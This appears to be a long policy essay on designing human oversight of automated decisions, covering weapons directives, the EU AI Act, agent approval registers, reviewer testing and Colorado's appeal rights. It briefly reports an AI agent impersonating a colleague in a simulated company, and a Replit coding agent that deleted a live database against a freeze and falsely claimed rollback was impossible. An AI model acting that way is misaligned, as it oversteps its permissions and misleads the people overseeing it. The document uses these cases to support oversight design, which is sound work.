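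For other weapons, the main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The Arms Control Association says the quoted phrase has lacked a clear definition. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended, it must stop or seek their input.

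The directive exempts some weapons from this senior review. One exemption covers systems that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for slower responses. An operator must supervise these systems, which may select only equipment as targets. Under the formula, delay would do so much harm that the Pentagon relies on supervision and limits set beforehand.

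The Senate draft would make "appropriate levels" more specific. Systems would have to let operators intervene and take manual control, and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses.

International rules are much less developed. In November 2026, the 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on autonomous weapons (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. The states did agree to start drafting rules over the next two years, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

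Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, a deployer may not act on a remote biometric identification match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each independently catches 60% of errors, together they catch 84%. With the earlier figures of a 0.5% error rate and a $5,000 loss, the second review prevents an average of $6 in losses per case, which still justifies spending another $4. The gain disappears if each reviewer relies on the other, as the officers did in Denise Green's case. The Act also lets EU or national law waive the second check where it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, areas where a false match can deprive someone of their freedom. The two-person requirement also starts only in December 2027.

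California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more selective. Health insurers may use AI to review claims, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that judgement after considering the patient's history. The ban does not mention approvals, so the law focuses reviewers' limited time on the decisions most likely to harm patients. It is less specific about how long the physician must spend on each refusal.

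### Approval rules for AI agents

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task, and most of them change nothing outside its own working files. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to get a file location from a colleague, Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for an answer until the run ended. Of its 98 actions, only renaming the account and sending the message changed anything in the outside systems. A person asked to approve all 98 would probably have stopped reading long before the end, but two requests would have been manageable.

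Much guidance for companies takes this selective approach. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) recommends a register of "consequential events", meaning actions with significant legal, financial, safety or similar effects. For each one, the company records why it matters, whether it is reversible, what check it needs, who approves it and where to escalate problems. For an agent at the benefits agency, part of the register might read:

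| Action | Can the agency undo it? | Check | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter to a claimant | Yes, by deleting the draft | None | None |
| Suspend a payment for five days | Yes, if payment resumes before the rent is due | Limit of 50 suspensions a day | Automatic rule |
| End a claim | Not reliably, once the rent is overdue | Agent stops until someone approves | Named benefits officer |
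| Delete a case file | No, once the backups expire | Agent has no permission to delete | Nobody |

The Forum recommends stricter limits on irreversible actions but does not require a human at every check. Fixed software rules can enforce some of these limits, and the Forum warns that frequent human checkpoints risk becoming routine approvals. It also advises companies to start with tasks where mistakes are minor and reversible, and to test agents in environments where they cannot do anything permanent.

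Under Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents, organisations should likewise define when a human must approve an action, such as before a payment or a permanent deletion. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, covers how the model itself should behave. According to THE Journal, the code puts human control above finishing a task, and under it a model should fail the task rather than work around the rules. The two approaches complement each other, because a well-behaved model may still misjudge which actions are dangerous and a permission system may have gaps. But it is far easier for a company to test whether a permission system blocks a deletion than whether a model will always stop.

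An accident in July 2025 shows why that difference matters. An AI coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, according to Fortune. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without his approval, but his instruction was only text, and the agent could still delete data. Its messages then wrongly stated that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. A company should rehearse recovery to find out which actions it can reverse, rather than ask the agent.

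Backups have limits too. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of AI agents. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent also does not recall a message it has sent, and may lead it to repeat a payment it has already made. These were mostly failures on test questions, so the proportions may differ in real businesses, but it is still risky to treat every action as reversible because a backup exists.

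A request for approval also has to reach someone who can judge it. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, observes that several coding agents ask people to approve commands whose consequences they can't realistically assess in the time available. Such a request satisfies a rule about human approval but adds almost nothing to *c*, the chance of catching an error. If nobody available can judge the action, the company should deny the agent permission to take it or limit the damage the action can do.

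### When waiting does the harm

Waiting for a human can also do irreversible harm. A patient may deteriorate while a physician reviews a claim, and a scammer may empty an account while an analyst looks at an alert. Sunstein raises the same difficulty about climate policy. The judge Richard Posner had argued that cutting emissions early preserves the option to slow warming at lower cost later. Sunstein agrees that this matters, but replies that money spent on new equipment can't be recovered either, and that moving away from fossil fuels may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has permanent risks of its own. He argues that irreversibility alone cannot settle a question when both choices involve it, but still concludes that the likely losses from climate change justify the investment.

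The review formula can account for this objection because *k* includes the harm done by delay. If waiting for a benefits officer caused each claimant an expected loss of $20, a review worth $15 would do more harm than good. The agency would then need a faster review or a different safeguard.

An organisation can often take a reversible step immediately and leave the irreversible one to a person. Suppose a bank's software flags a $3,000 transfer as a possible scam, and one in ten such alerts is correct. Blocking the transfer for an hour costs an honest customer perhaps $5 in inconvenience, which averages $4.50 per alert. Letting it through while an analyst checks would lose an average of $300 per alert if the money can't be recovered. The software should therefore block the transfer immediately. Closing the customer's account on the same evidence would be wrong nine times out of ten and could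 leave an honest person without access to their wages, so that should wait for the analyst.

A temporary block can cause permanent harm if the analyst never reviews it, just as the suspension of the tenant's benefit led to eviction. The bank can prevent this by making the block expire after an hour unless a named person renews it.

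## Designing the approval step and testing the reviewers

Suppose the benefits agency requires an officer's approval before its software can end a claim. The rule protects claimants only if the officer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones and is willing to reject the wrong ones. That depends partly on details an agency may leave to the screen's designer, such as how many cases an officer gets per hour and which button is easier to press.

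### Who reviews

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) takes four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. An overseer must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted person may lack), and the motivation to do the job properly. All four are necessary. An officer who understands payroll records but needs a manager's permission to reject a recommendation fails the first condition, and one whose bonus depends on money saved may fail the last.

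Reviewers also need to know what their job is. Faas and colleagues held four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's marking of student tests and then designed a better screen for doing so. One of the main things participants wanted was a clear understanding of their role and responsibilities. The benefits agency could state the officer's task at the top of the screen by asking, "Does this claimant have a job?" The officer has to look at the evidence to answer that, whereas an officer who sees only "Approve?" can rely on the software's reputation.

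### A lead mistaken for evidence

Some of the people involved in a British police approval step misunderstood their role. Officers can compare a picture of a suspect, for instance from CCTV, with images of known people in the Police National Database. Police call this retrospective facial recognition, to distinguish it from live scanning of a crowd. The database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology. The software lists the most similar images, and an operator verifies the matches and passes them to the investigating officers, so both the operator and the officers handle a match before it leads to an arrest.

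In November 2026 HMICFRS, the inspectorate of police in England and Wales, published a report on retrospective facial recognition searches. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, the inspectorate found that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence (a lead that needs further enquiries) rather than evidence. Some did not always make enough enquiries to corroborate a match before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the results so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Users had also searched with pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

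Police made 291,341 such searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software. The software can return a match whether or not the suspect is in the database, so the 74% is not a success rate. Even if it wrongly matched only one face in a million, a search of 16.5 million records would return 16 or 17 wrong people, along with the right one if present.

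An operator can discard the faces that plainly differ, but the software chose the rest because they look like the suspect. Comparing the same two faces again adds little, so the investigator needs a different kind of information. Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*, describes how police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, over a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. When a suspect lives that far from the crime, an officer who has only a face match should look for other evidence that places the person in the town, such as phone or bank records.

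The inspectors also reported that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. According to research cited by CaraComp, the best-performing system as of March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. An officer who has learned how far to trust such software from easy cases will trust it too much with the people it most often misidentifies.

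Police do not always log their searches, so it is hard to say how often a match alone has led to an arrest. The inspectors blamed the law for some of the confusion, since no comprehensive statute covers the technology and forces struggle to work out which safeguards they need. A week earlier the government had promised new laws and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, has asked forces for better training, clearer staff roles and clear senior oversight, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

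Training helps only the officers who remember it. A force could also build the rule into the form officers complete before an arrest, by requiring them to enter evidence other than the suspect's face. An officer could still give a weak answer, but a supervisor or a court could read it.

### What the reviewer sees, and when

The screen at the benefits agency likewise needs to show the payroll record, with its name, date of birth and address, next to the tenant's claim, so that the officer can see if the software has confused the tenant with someone who has a job.

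An officer who reads "Recommendation: end claim" before opening the payroll record will tend to look for reasons to agree with it. An obvious remedy is to have the officer decide before seeing the recommendation.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. Participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that sometimes gave bad advice. Some saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, wait for it to appear, or click to ask for it. These obstacles made people less likely to accept bad advice than explanations alone did, though they still accepted some of it. The designs that reduced this overreliance most were the ones participants liked least. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the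 obstacles, so an agency that introduces one may help its most careful officers more than its careless ones.

Advice about carbohydrates is much simpler than the long, fluent arguments that language models now produce. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies with GPT-4, a model from 2023. In the first, 192 people answered hard two-choice questions on subjects they were unlikely to know. They knew the model was usually but not always right (it answered 75% of the questions correctly). They estimated the probability of each answer before and after talking to the model. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for both answers.

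Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. For example, if the model was wrong on a quarter of the questions, a 4-point fall in accuracy on the rest would cancel out a 12-point rise on that quarter. This trade might still be worthwhile for the benefits agency, because wrongly ending a claim does far more harm than wrongly leaving one open.

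In the second study, participants read long answers from the model and checked them online. One group also had the model's guidance on how to research its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. Giving reviewers time and a search engine is not enough, because someone who expects the model to be right can find support for a wrong answer. Newer models may make this worse. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which models argued for an answer that was right only half the time. Judges agreed with stronger models more often, and so made more mistakes.

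The agency could have officers look at the claim and the payroll record, enter "has a job", "has no job" or "cannot tell", and only then see the recommendation. The record would show both judgements. This takes longer than checking a recommendation, because the officer has to do the whole task. If the agency does not have enough staff time to do this for every case, it could do it for one in ten, chosen at random. That would at least show how often officers reach the software's answer without its help.

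### Time and the price of saying no

Participants in the workshops run by Faas and colleagues had 20 minutes to check the marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline marks or on the kinds of answers the system handled badly. Some concentrated on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is understandable but leaves the system's marks on the harder ones unchecked.

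Borderline cases are a sensible place to start, but the agency should add a random sample of the cases with the highest confidence scores, because those can be wrong too. If two claimants share a name and a date of birth, for example, the software may give a mistaken match a near-perfect score.

The agency also has to work out how many cases its officers can handle. Suppose the software recommends ending 400 claims a day and a proper review takes six minutes. Reviewing them all would take 40 hours. Three officers who each spend six hours a day on reviews have 18 hours, enough for 180 cases. If the agency sends them all 400, they will have 2 minutes and 42 seconds for each case and will have to skip part of the review. It would be better to limit the software to 180 recommendations a day, or to hire more officers, than to rush the reviews.

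Refusing can also take an officer more time and effort than approving. An officer who must clear 15 cases an hour has four minutes for each. If approving takes one click but refusing requires a 20-minute written justification, one refusal uses up the time for five cases. A manager who questions every refusal but no approvals adds to the pressure to approve, even without telling anyone to do so. The agency can require a short reason for either decision, based on a fact from the file rather than the recommendation itself. It should also judge officers by how many of their decisions were right, which requires a way to check those decisions.

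### Second reviewers and missed deadlines

A second officer is most useful where the first disagrees with the software or cannot tell whether it is right, and where a mistake could not be repaired. The second officer should decide without seeing the first's answer, so that neither relies on the other.

The design also has to cover requests that nobody answers, because officers fall ill and some requests go to people who have left. The software must never treat silence as approval of an irreversible step. If no officer has looked at the tenant's case after five days, the request should go to a named deputy and payment should continue, since the agency can try to recover an overpayment later but cannot give her back a flat she has lost.

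The safe default when nobody responds depends on the action. If an insurer doesn't answer a hospital's request for urgent treatment, the effect is the same as a refusal, so the request should go quickly to someone else who can approve it. In every case, the organisation should count its missed deadlines. If a fifth of requests expire unanswered, the approval step isn't working, even if the screen is well designed.

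### Fair and discriminatory advice

Even attentive reviewers can miss an entire class of errors. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran one of the largest experiments on this question, with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received discriminatory recommendations from a generic system, and others received recommendations from a system programmed to be fair.

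The professionals followed the generic system and the fair system equally often. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination when they used the generic system. With the fair system, their choices showed less gender bias, but their own prejudices still affected the results. The choice of system therefore affected fairness more than the presence of a reviewer did.

After the experiment, the researchers held interviews and workshops. Participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the interviews showed that they needed guidance on when to override a recommendation. Specialists in fair AI argued for looking at the whole system around the decision rather than expecting the reviewer to correct it. An experiment cannot reproduce the pressures of a real job, where a bad hire has consequences, but those pressures could easily make people defer more to the recommendations.

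Discrimination is hard to catch partly because it may not be visible in any one file. Suppose software rejects 500 of 1,000 men and 600 of 1,000 equally qualified women. About 100 women lose out because of their sex, but each of the 600 rejections may come with a plausible reason, and a reviewer reading them one by one cannot tell which 100 are unjust. An employer can test for this by giving reviewers, at different times, pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the answers, but finding discrimination in real decisions takes an outcome audit.

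### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Managers often use the override rate to check whether reviewers are doing anything. A rate of zero over thousands of cases is a bad sign unless the software is nearly perfect. But a higher rate does not show that reviewers are overriding the right cases.

The agency can test its reviewers with seeded errors, which are cases it knows are wrong and mixes in with the others. Suppose two officers, Ruth and Omar, each review the same 1,000 recommendations to end a claim. The agency has made 50 of them wrong and checked that the other 950 are right. Each officer rejects 40. Ruth chooses hers by reading the files, while Omar picks his at random because he has noticed that his manager likes to see some rejections.

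| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rejected | 40 | 40 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 20 | 2 |
| Correct recommendations rejected, out of 950 | 20 | 38 |
| Hit rate | 40% | 4% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.1% | 4% |
| d′ | 1.8 | 0 |

The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the officer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct ones that the officer rejects. Both are needed, because an officer who rejected everything would have a perfect hit rate.

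The last row combines them into a measure called d-prime (d′), which comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. Imagine that every case makes Ruth suspicious to some degree, and that she rejects those above a certain level. Her suspicions about correct recommendations form one bell curve, and her suspicions about wrong ones form another, further to the right. d′ is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations and assuming that the curves are equally wide. The formula is

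d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, because half of the curve lies below its middle. For Ruth, *z*(0.40) is −0.25 and *z*(0.021) is −2.03, so d′ is about 1.8. Omar's two rates are equal, so his d′ is 0. Right and wrong cases look the same to him because he isn't looking.

d′ separates skill from caution. Ruth could become more cautious and reject anything slightly odd. With the same d′, she could raise her hit rate to 80%, but her false-alarm rate would rise to about 17%. In the test she would catch 20 more errors and reject about 146 more correct recommendations. At the earlier costs of $5,000 for a wrongful cut and $100 for a wrongly rejected recommendation, that is a gain of $100,000 for a loss of $14,600.

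The same change would be a mistake on real cases. If the software is wrong in only 0.5% of cases, 1,000 of them contain five errors. Ruth would catch two more errors, which saves $10,000, but she would also reject about 153 more correct recommendations, which costs $15,300. Greater caution saves money only if more than about 0.8% of recommendations are wrong. The agency should use seeded errors to measure how often reviewers catch errors and how often they reject correct recommendations, then apply those rates to the number of errors it expects in real work.

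### Running a test with seeded errors

Airport security has long used a similar method. Software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener notices. An agency that reviews claims could proceed as follows:

1. Collect mistakes that have really happened, such as cases that claimants won on appeal, and build fictional claims with the same faults.
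2. Tell officers that some cases are tests, without telling them which.
3. Mix the tests into the ordinary queue, with the same deadlines and the same screen.
4. Intercept every test after the officer decides, so that no letter or payment change can reach a real person.
5. Count hits for each type of error separately, and check a sample of the real cases thoroughly to estimate false alarms.
6. Show officers what they missed soon afterwards.

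Each type of error should be counted separately because an average can hide a complete failure on one type. An officer may catch nine out of ten wrong names and never notice an outdated payroll record. If every officer misses the same type of error, the fault probably lies with the screen or the instructions. A test can also include an error that is visible only in a document the officer has to open, which shows whether anyone opens it.

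A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's hit rate. Ruth's 20 hits out of 50 are consistent with a true rate of about 28% to 54%. If she had caught four out of ten, the range would be about 17% to 69%, too wide to compare her with a colleague. An agency with few cases should pool results across officers and use them to judge the approval step, not individuals.

The same test can show whether a second reviewer adds anything. Ruth missed 30 of the 50 errors. A colleague who also catches 40%, and whose mistakes are unrelated to Ruth's, should catch about 12 of those 30. If the colleague catches only three, the two are missing mostly the same errors, and the agency would do better to give the colleague different information.

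People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for objects in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A single test full of errors will therefore make reviewers look better than they are on an ordinary day, when errors are rare.

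Permanent testing avoids much of this problem, because the ordinary queue always contains some errors. It may also keep reviewers alert. In the earlier example, officers caught only 30% of errors once the software's error rate fell to 0.2%. If adding 50 seeded errors to every 1,000 real cases brought the catch rate back to 60%, the agency would prevent an average of 0.6 more wrongful cuts, worth $3,000 to claimants. Reviewing the extra cases would cost $200, at $4 each. An agency should measure whether its officers improve this much, since they may just learn to recognise the tests.

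### Evidence before reliance

Laws often require human oversight without requiring anyone to measure it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies and found that they gave people oversight duties the evidence suggests they cannot perform reliably. People follow bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases.

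Green's second objection is that human oversight policies let governments adopt algorithms the public would otherwise reject, because the promise of oversight makes the algorithms seem safe. When an algorithm goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame the officer who approved the decision, who becomes what Elish called a moral crumple zone. Oversight that does not work is therefore worse than none, since it legitimizes a bad system and shifts the blame for its failures.

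He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision at all, and that research supports the form of oversight it plans. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. The Bank of England and FSB officials who spoke in May 2026 had similar doubts about reviewers, but trusted in holding senior people accountable instead.

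One reply to Green is that some checks do work. An officer who reads Denise Green's whole plate would not stop her car. A benefits officer who sees two different dates of birth can tell that the software has matched the wrong person, and an engineer can refuse a command to delete the live database. In each case it takes the reviewer only seconds to compare the output with something the machine did not produce.

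Research on people working with AI supports this distinction. A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), summarised by Recchia and colleagues, found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. But where people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful experiment by Bowman and colleagues, and concluded that its results were good probably partly because participants knew facts the model lacked. People could do well by answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, which takes no skill at spotting a bad argument. That advantage shrinks for general knowledge as models learn more, but it should last longer for facts the model cannot get, such as what the tenant says when an officer phones her.

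The average result in that review also depends on counting all mistakes equally. Software that is right in 99.5% of cases makes five errors in 1,000. With Ruth's hit and false-alarm rates, a reviewer would catch two of them and wrongly reject about 21 correct recommendations, so accuracy would fall to 97.6%. But the two errors would have cost claimants $10,000, while the 21 rejections cost $2,100 and the reviews $4,000. Ruth's reviews would therefore save about $3,900 overall, despite lowering accuracy.

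Human checks are much weaker against errors that leave no trace in the file. Reviewers are unlikely to notice that a probability of 91% should have been 95%, that a group fares slightly worse than it should, or that the payroll record on their screen is as outdated as the one the software used. The agency needs better data and outcome audits to address these errors, because a second signature will not help.

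This reply limits Green's first objection but does not answer his second. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 cuts the benefits software recommends are wrong. Ruth, who did respectably in the test, would catch 80 of them, and 120 people would still lose money they were entitled to. An agency that published only her hit rate could truthfully say that its human oversight works. The evidence Green demands should therefore cover the software and the reviewers together, and the agency should decide before launch how many wrongful cuts it would accept after review.

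## Telling the affected person and hearing the appeal

Some wrong decisions will get past any reviewer. The person affected can often spot the mistake at once, as the benefits claimant knew she had no job, but only if someone tells them what the decision was based on.

### A refused flat in Denver

Suppose Dana Ruiz applies to rent a $1,600-a-month flat in Denver on 1 February 2027. The letting company runs her details through screening software, which gives her 58 points out of 100. The company accepts nobody below 65, so an employee refuses her the same day. The software has counted a 2024 eviction case against her. The court dismissed that case, but a data broker recorded it as a win for the landlord.

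To put this right, Ruiz has to learn that software was involved and why it gave her a low score. She then has to correct the court record, get a person to decide again, and receive the answer while it can still help her. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed with Colorado's attorney general in October 2026, argues that a person invited to appeal must also be able to identify the grounds of the decision and investigate what may be wrong with them.

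Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* is one of the most detailed American laws on these steps. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. It covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 about housing, jobs, education, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect.

However, the new law may not be enforceable in January. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging it in court, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the suit could delay the law's start. A federal court had already blocked enforcement of the earlier law in April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Staney reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026) that enforcement remains on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. The attorney general adopted detailed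 rules on 19 November, but Staney describes them as not yet final.

### When a score counts

The Colorado law applies when software "materially influences" a decision. The software's output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending. Trivial and clerical uses do not count. Ruiz's case clearly meets this test, because the score alone ruled her out.

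It is harder to tell whether a score influenced a decision when the person deciding also considered much else. Under the adopted rules, as Staney quotes them, a score or ranking that the company looks at before or during a decision is "presumed to Materially Influence" it. One of the rules' examples is a hiring manager who interviews every candidate, studies their work and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the interviews and the review of candidates' work, which can include the time, expertise and authority the manager had to reach their own view. A manager who simply hires the top name on the list cannot rebut it.

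In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected to an October draft that presumed the software had influenced a decision whenever the decision-maker had seen its output and the outcome matched it. It is true that this presumption would also cover a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the software, but people who see a recommendation first tend to look for reasons to agree with it, and may sincerely believe that they decided alone. The employer also holds the evidence of what its manager did, while the candidate has none, so it makes sense to require the employer to produce it.

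A company that rebuts the presumption by proving that its first decision was genuinely human owes the applicant no explanation under this law. As a side effect, an applicant refused by a careful manager may learn less than one refused by a careless manager.

### Two letters about the same refusal

Before using the software, the letting company must give Ruiz a clear notice that the software will play a part in the decision. A prominent link near the application form is enough. The notice is most useful if she sees it before she pays an application fee, when she can still ask which records the company will check.

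Within 30 days of refusing someone, the company must describe the decision and the software's part in it in plain language, and explain the person's rights. It must also tell the person how to find out the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The statute does not expressly require the company to say why it refused the person.

A first draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), filled that gap in August by requiring the principal reasons. The department later revised it. Under the draft, a company could not merely cite its "internal standards or policies", but it could cite an applicant's "credit score and length of employment". That is a low bar, because the company would not have to say what was wrong with either.

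Suppose the screening software adds up points like this:

| Factor | Points available | Ruiz's points | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Court records | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Payment history | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Years of renting | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| **Total** | **100** | **58** | **42** |

A poor letter would read:

> Thank you for your interest in Flat 4B. After careful review, we are unable to approve your application. We based this decision on our internal standards and on information from third parties. We use advanced technology to treat every applicant fairly.

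A good one would read:

> We refused your application for Flat 4B on 1 February 2027. HomeCheck 5.1, a screening program made by Alder Systems, gave you 58 points out of 100, and we refuse anyone below 65. Our employee J. Park saw the score but not the records behind it. You lost 15 points because your income is only 2.4 times the rent, 10 because of two late payments last year, and 13 because the data broker Brightfile told us that a landlord won an eviction case against you in March 2024. Without the eviction record you would have scored 71, and we would have accepted you. If any of this is wrong, reply to this email or call us. A manager who had no part in the refusal will look at your evidence and decide again. We will hold the flat until 9 February.

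The second letter lists three factors because full points for any one of them would have raised Ruiz's score above 65. If the company had listed only the biggest factor, she would have read about her income, which is correct, and would not have learned about the court record.

In many models, the effect of one fact depends on the others, so the score is not a simple sum of points. The company can still rerun the software with one fact changed and report the new score, if it has kept the version it used.

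### Correcting the court record

Colorado lets Ruiz correct factual mistakes in the data, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". So she can correct the court record that lowered her score, but she cannot demand a higher score. Under the August draft, the company would then have to repeat the decision with the corrected data. If the company had got the data from someone else and had no documents to support it, her word that the data was wrong would be enough.

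Correcting the letting company's files will not help Ruiz with the next landlord, who may buy the same record from the same broker, so she needs the broker's name. The August draft required companies to name every source, including the original one behind a broker. Crenshaw replied that large companies cannot trace all of their suppliers' sources and should only have to disclose categories, such as "public records". A category would not tell Ruiz whom to write to. Crenshaw's fallback, naming only the company's direct supplier, is more reasonable because it would lead her to Brightfile, which could tell her where it got the record.

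### The second decision

Ruiz can also ask for what Colorado calls meaningful human review. The company must designate a trained person with authority to change the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence available, know the software's limits and the main factors behind its output, and not "default to the system output". Here the primary evidence is the court's order dismissing the case, rather than the broker's summary of it. Staney reports that under the adopted rules AI may not assist in the review.

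The August draft added that, where feasible, the reviewer should be neither the person who made the first decision nor that person's subordinate. It also said that reviewers should choose the kind of review that could change the outcome. They should examine the software if it seems to have malfunctioned, and the evidence if the software lacked an important fact.

One of the draft's examples shows how this choice can go wrong. A shop's software refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer finds that the software worked properly and the customer's credit score was below the limit. The reviewer may stop there. But Ruiz's software also worked properly, and the mistake was in the data. A reviewer should at least ask the applicant whether the decisive fact is true.

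Companies owe a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the August draft, this depended on factors such as the harm, whether it was reversible, and the cost of the review. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable if the refusal severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need, for example if they lost their home.

The deadlines are a bigger problem for someone looking for a flat. The company could send its letter as late as 3 March. If Ruiz asked for a review that day, the company would have 10 days to confirm her request and until 17 April, 45 days after she asked, to finish the review. By then somebody else would be living in Flat 4B. The August draft would have suspended the refusal during the review "where possible". Holding the flat costs the company about $370 a week in rent. It can afford a week for applicants who reply quickly, but hardly the 75 days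 that the letter and review could take together.

If the flat is no longer available, the reviewer should offer Ruiz the next similar one and refund her fee. A letter that only admits the mistake would neither get her a flat nor return her money. The August draft also required the reviewer to give reasons specific to her evidence, instead of repeating a general description of how the software works.

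The Colorado statute requires the company to keep records for at least three years after the decision, compared with six months for logs under the EU AI Act. But the requirement covers only records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance". The statute includes version numbers as a possible example, but not an applicant's score or the data behind it, so a cautious company would keep the score and the data too.

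Ruiz cannot sue under this law if the company ignores her. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the financial year that includes the law's first six months, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. Ruiz keeps any claims she has under other laws, such as those against discrimination.

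### California, Europe and Britain

California's new rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. California's rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only software that replaces human decision-making. Software does not count as replacing it if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The employee who looked only at Ruiz's score would not meet these conditions.

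A business covered by the rules must tell people beforehand how the software works and what will happen if they opt out. It doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone with authority to overturn the decision. For some uses it has to offer neither, including certain hiring and admissions tools that assess only the ability to perform and do not unlawfully discriminate. Opting out would let Ruiz avoid the faulty score, but she would have to choose before knowing that anything was wrong. By the time she could appeal, she would know what to dispute but might already have lost the flat.

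When a company makes a solely automated decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, Article 22 of the EU's GDPR lets that person demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The CJEU applied Article 22 to credit scores in SCHUFA.

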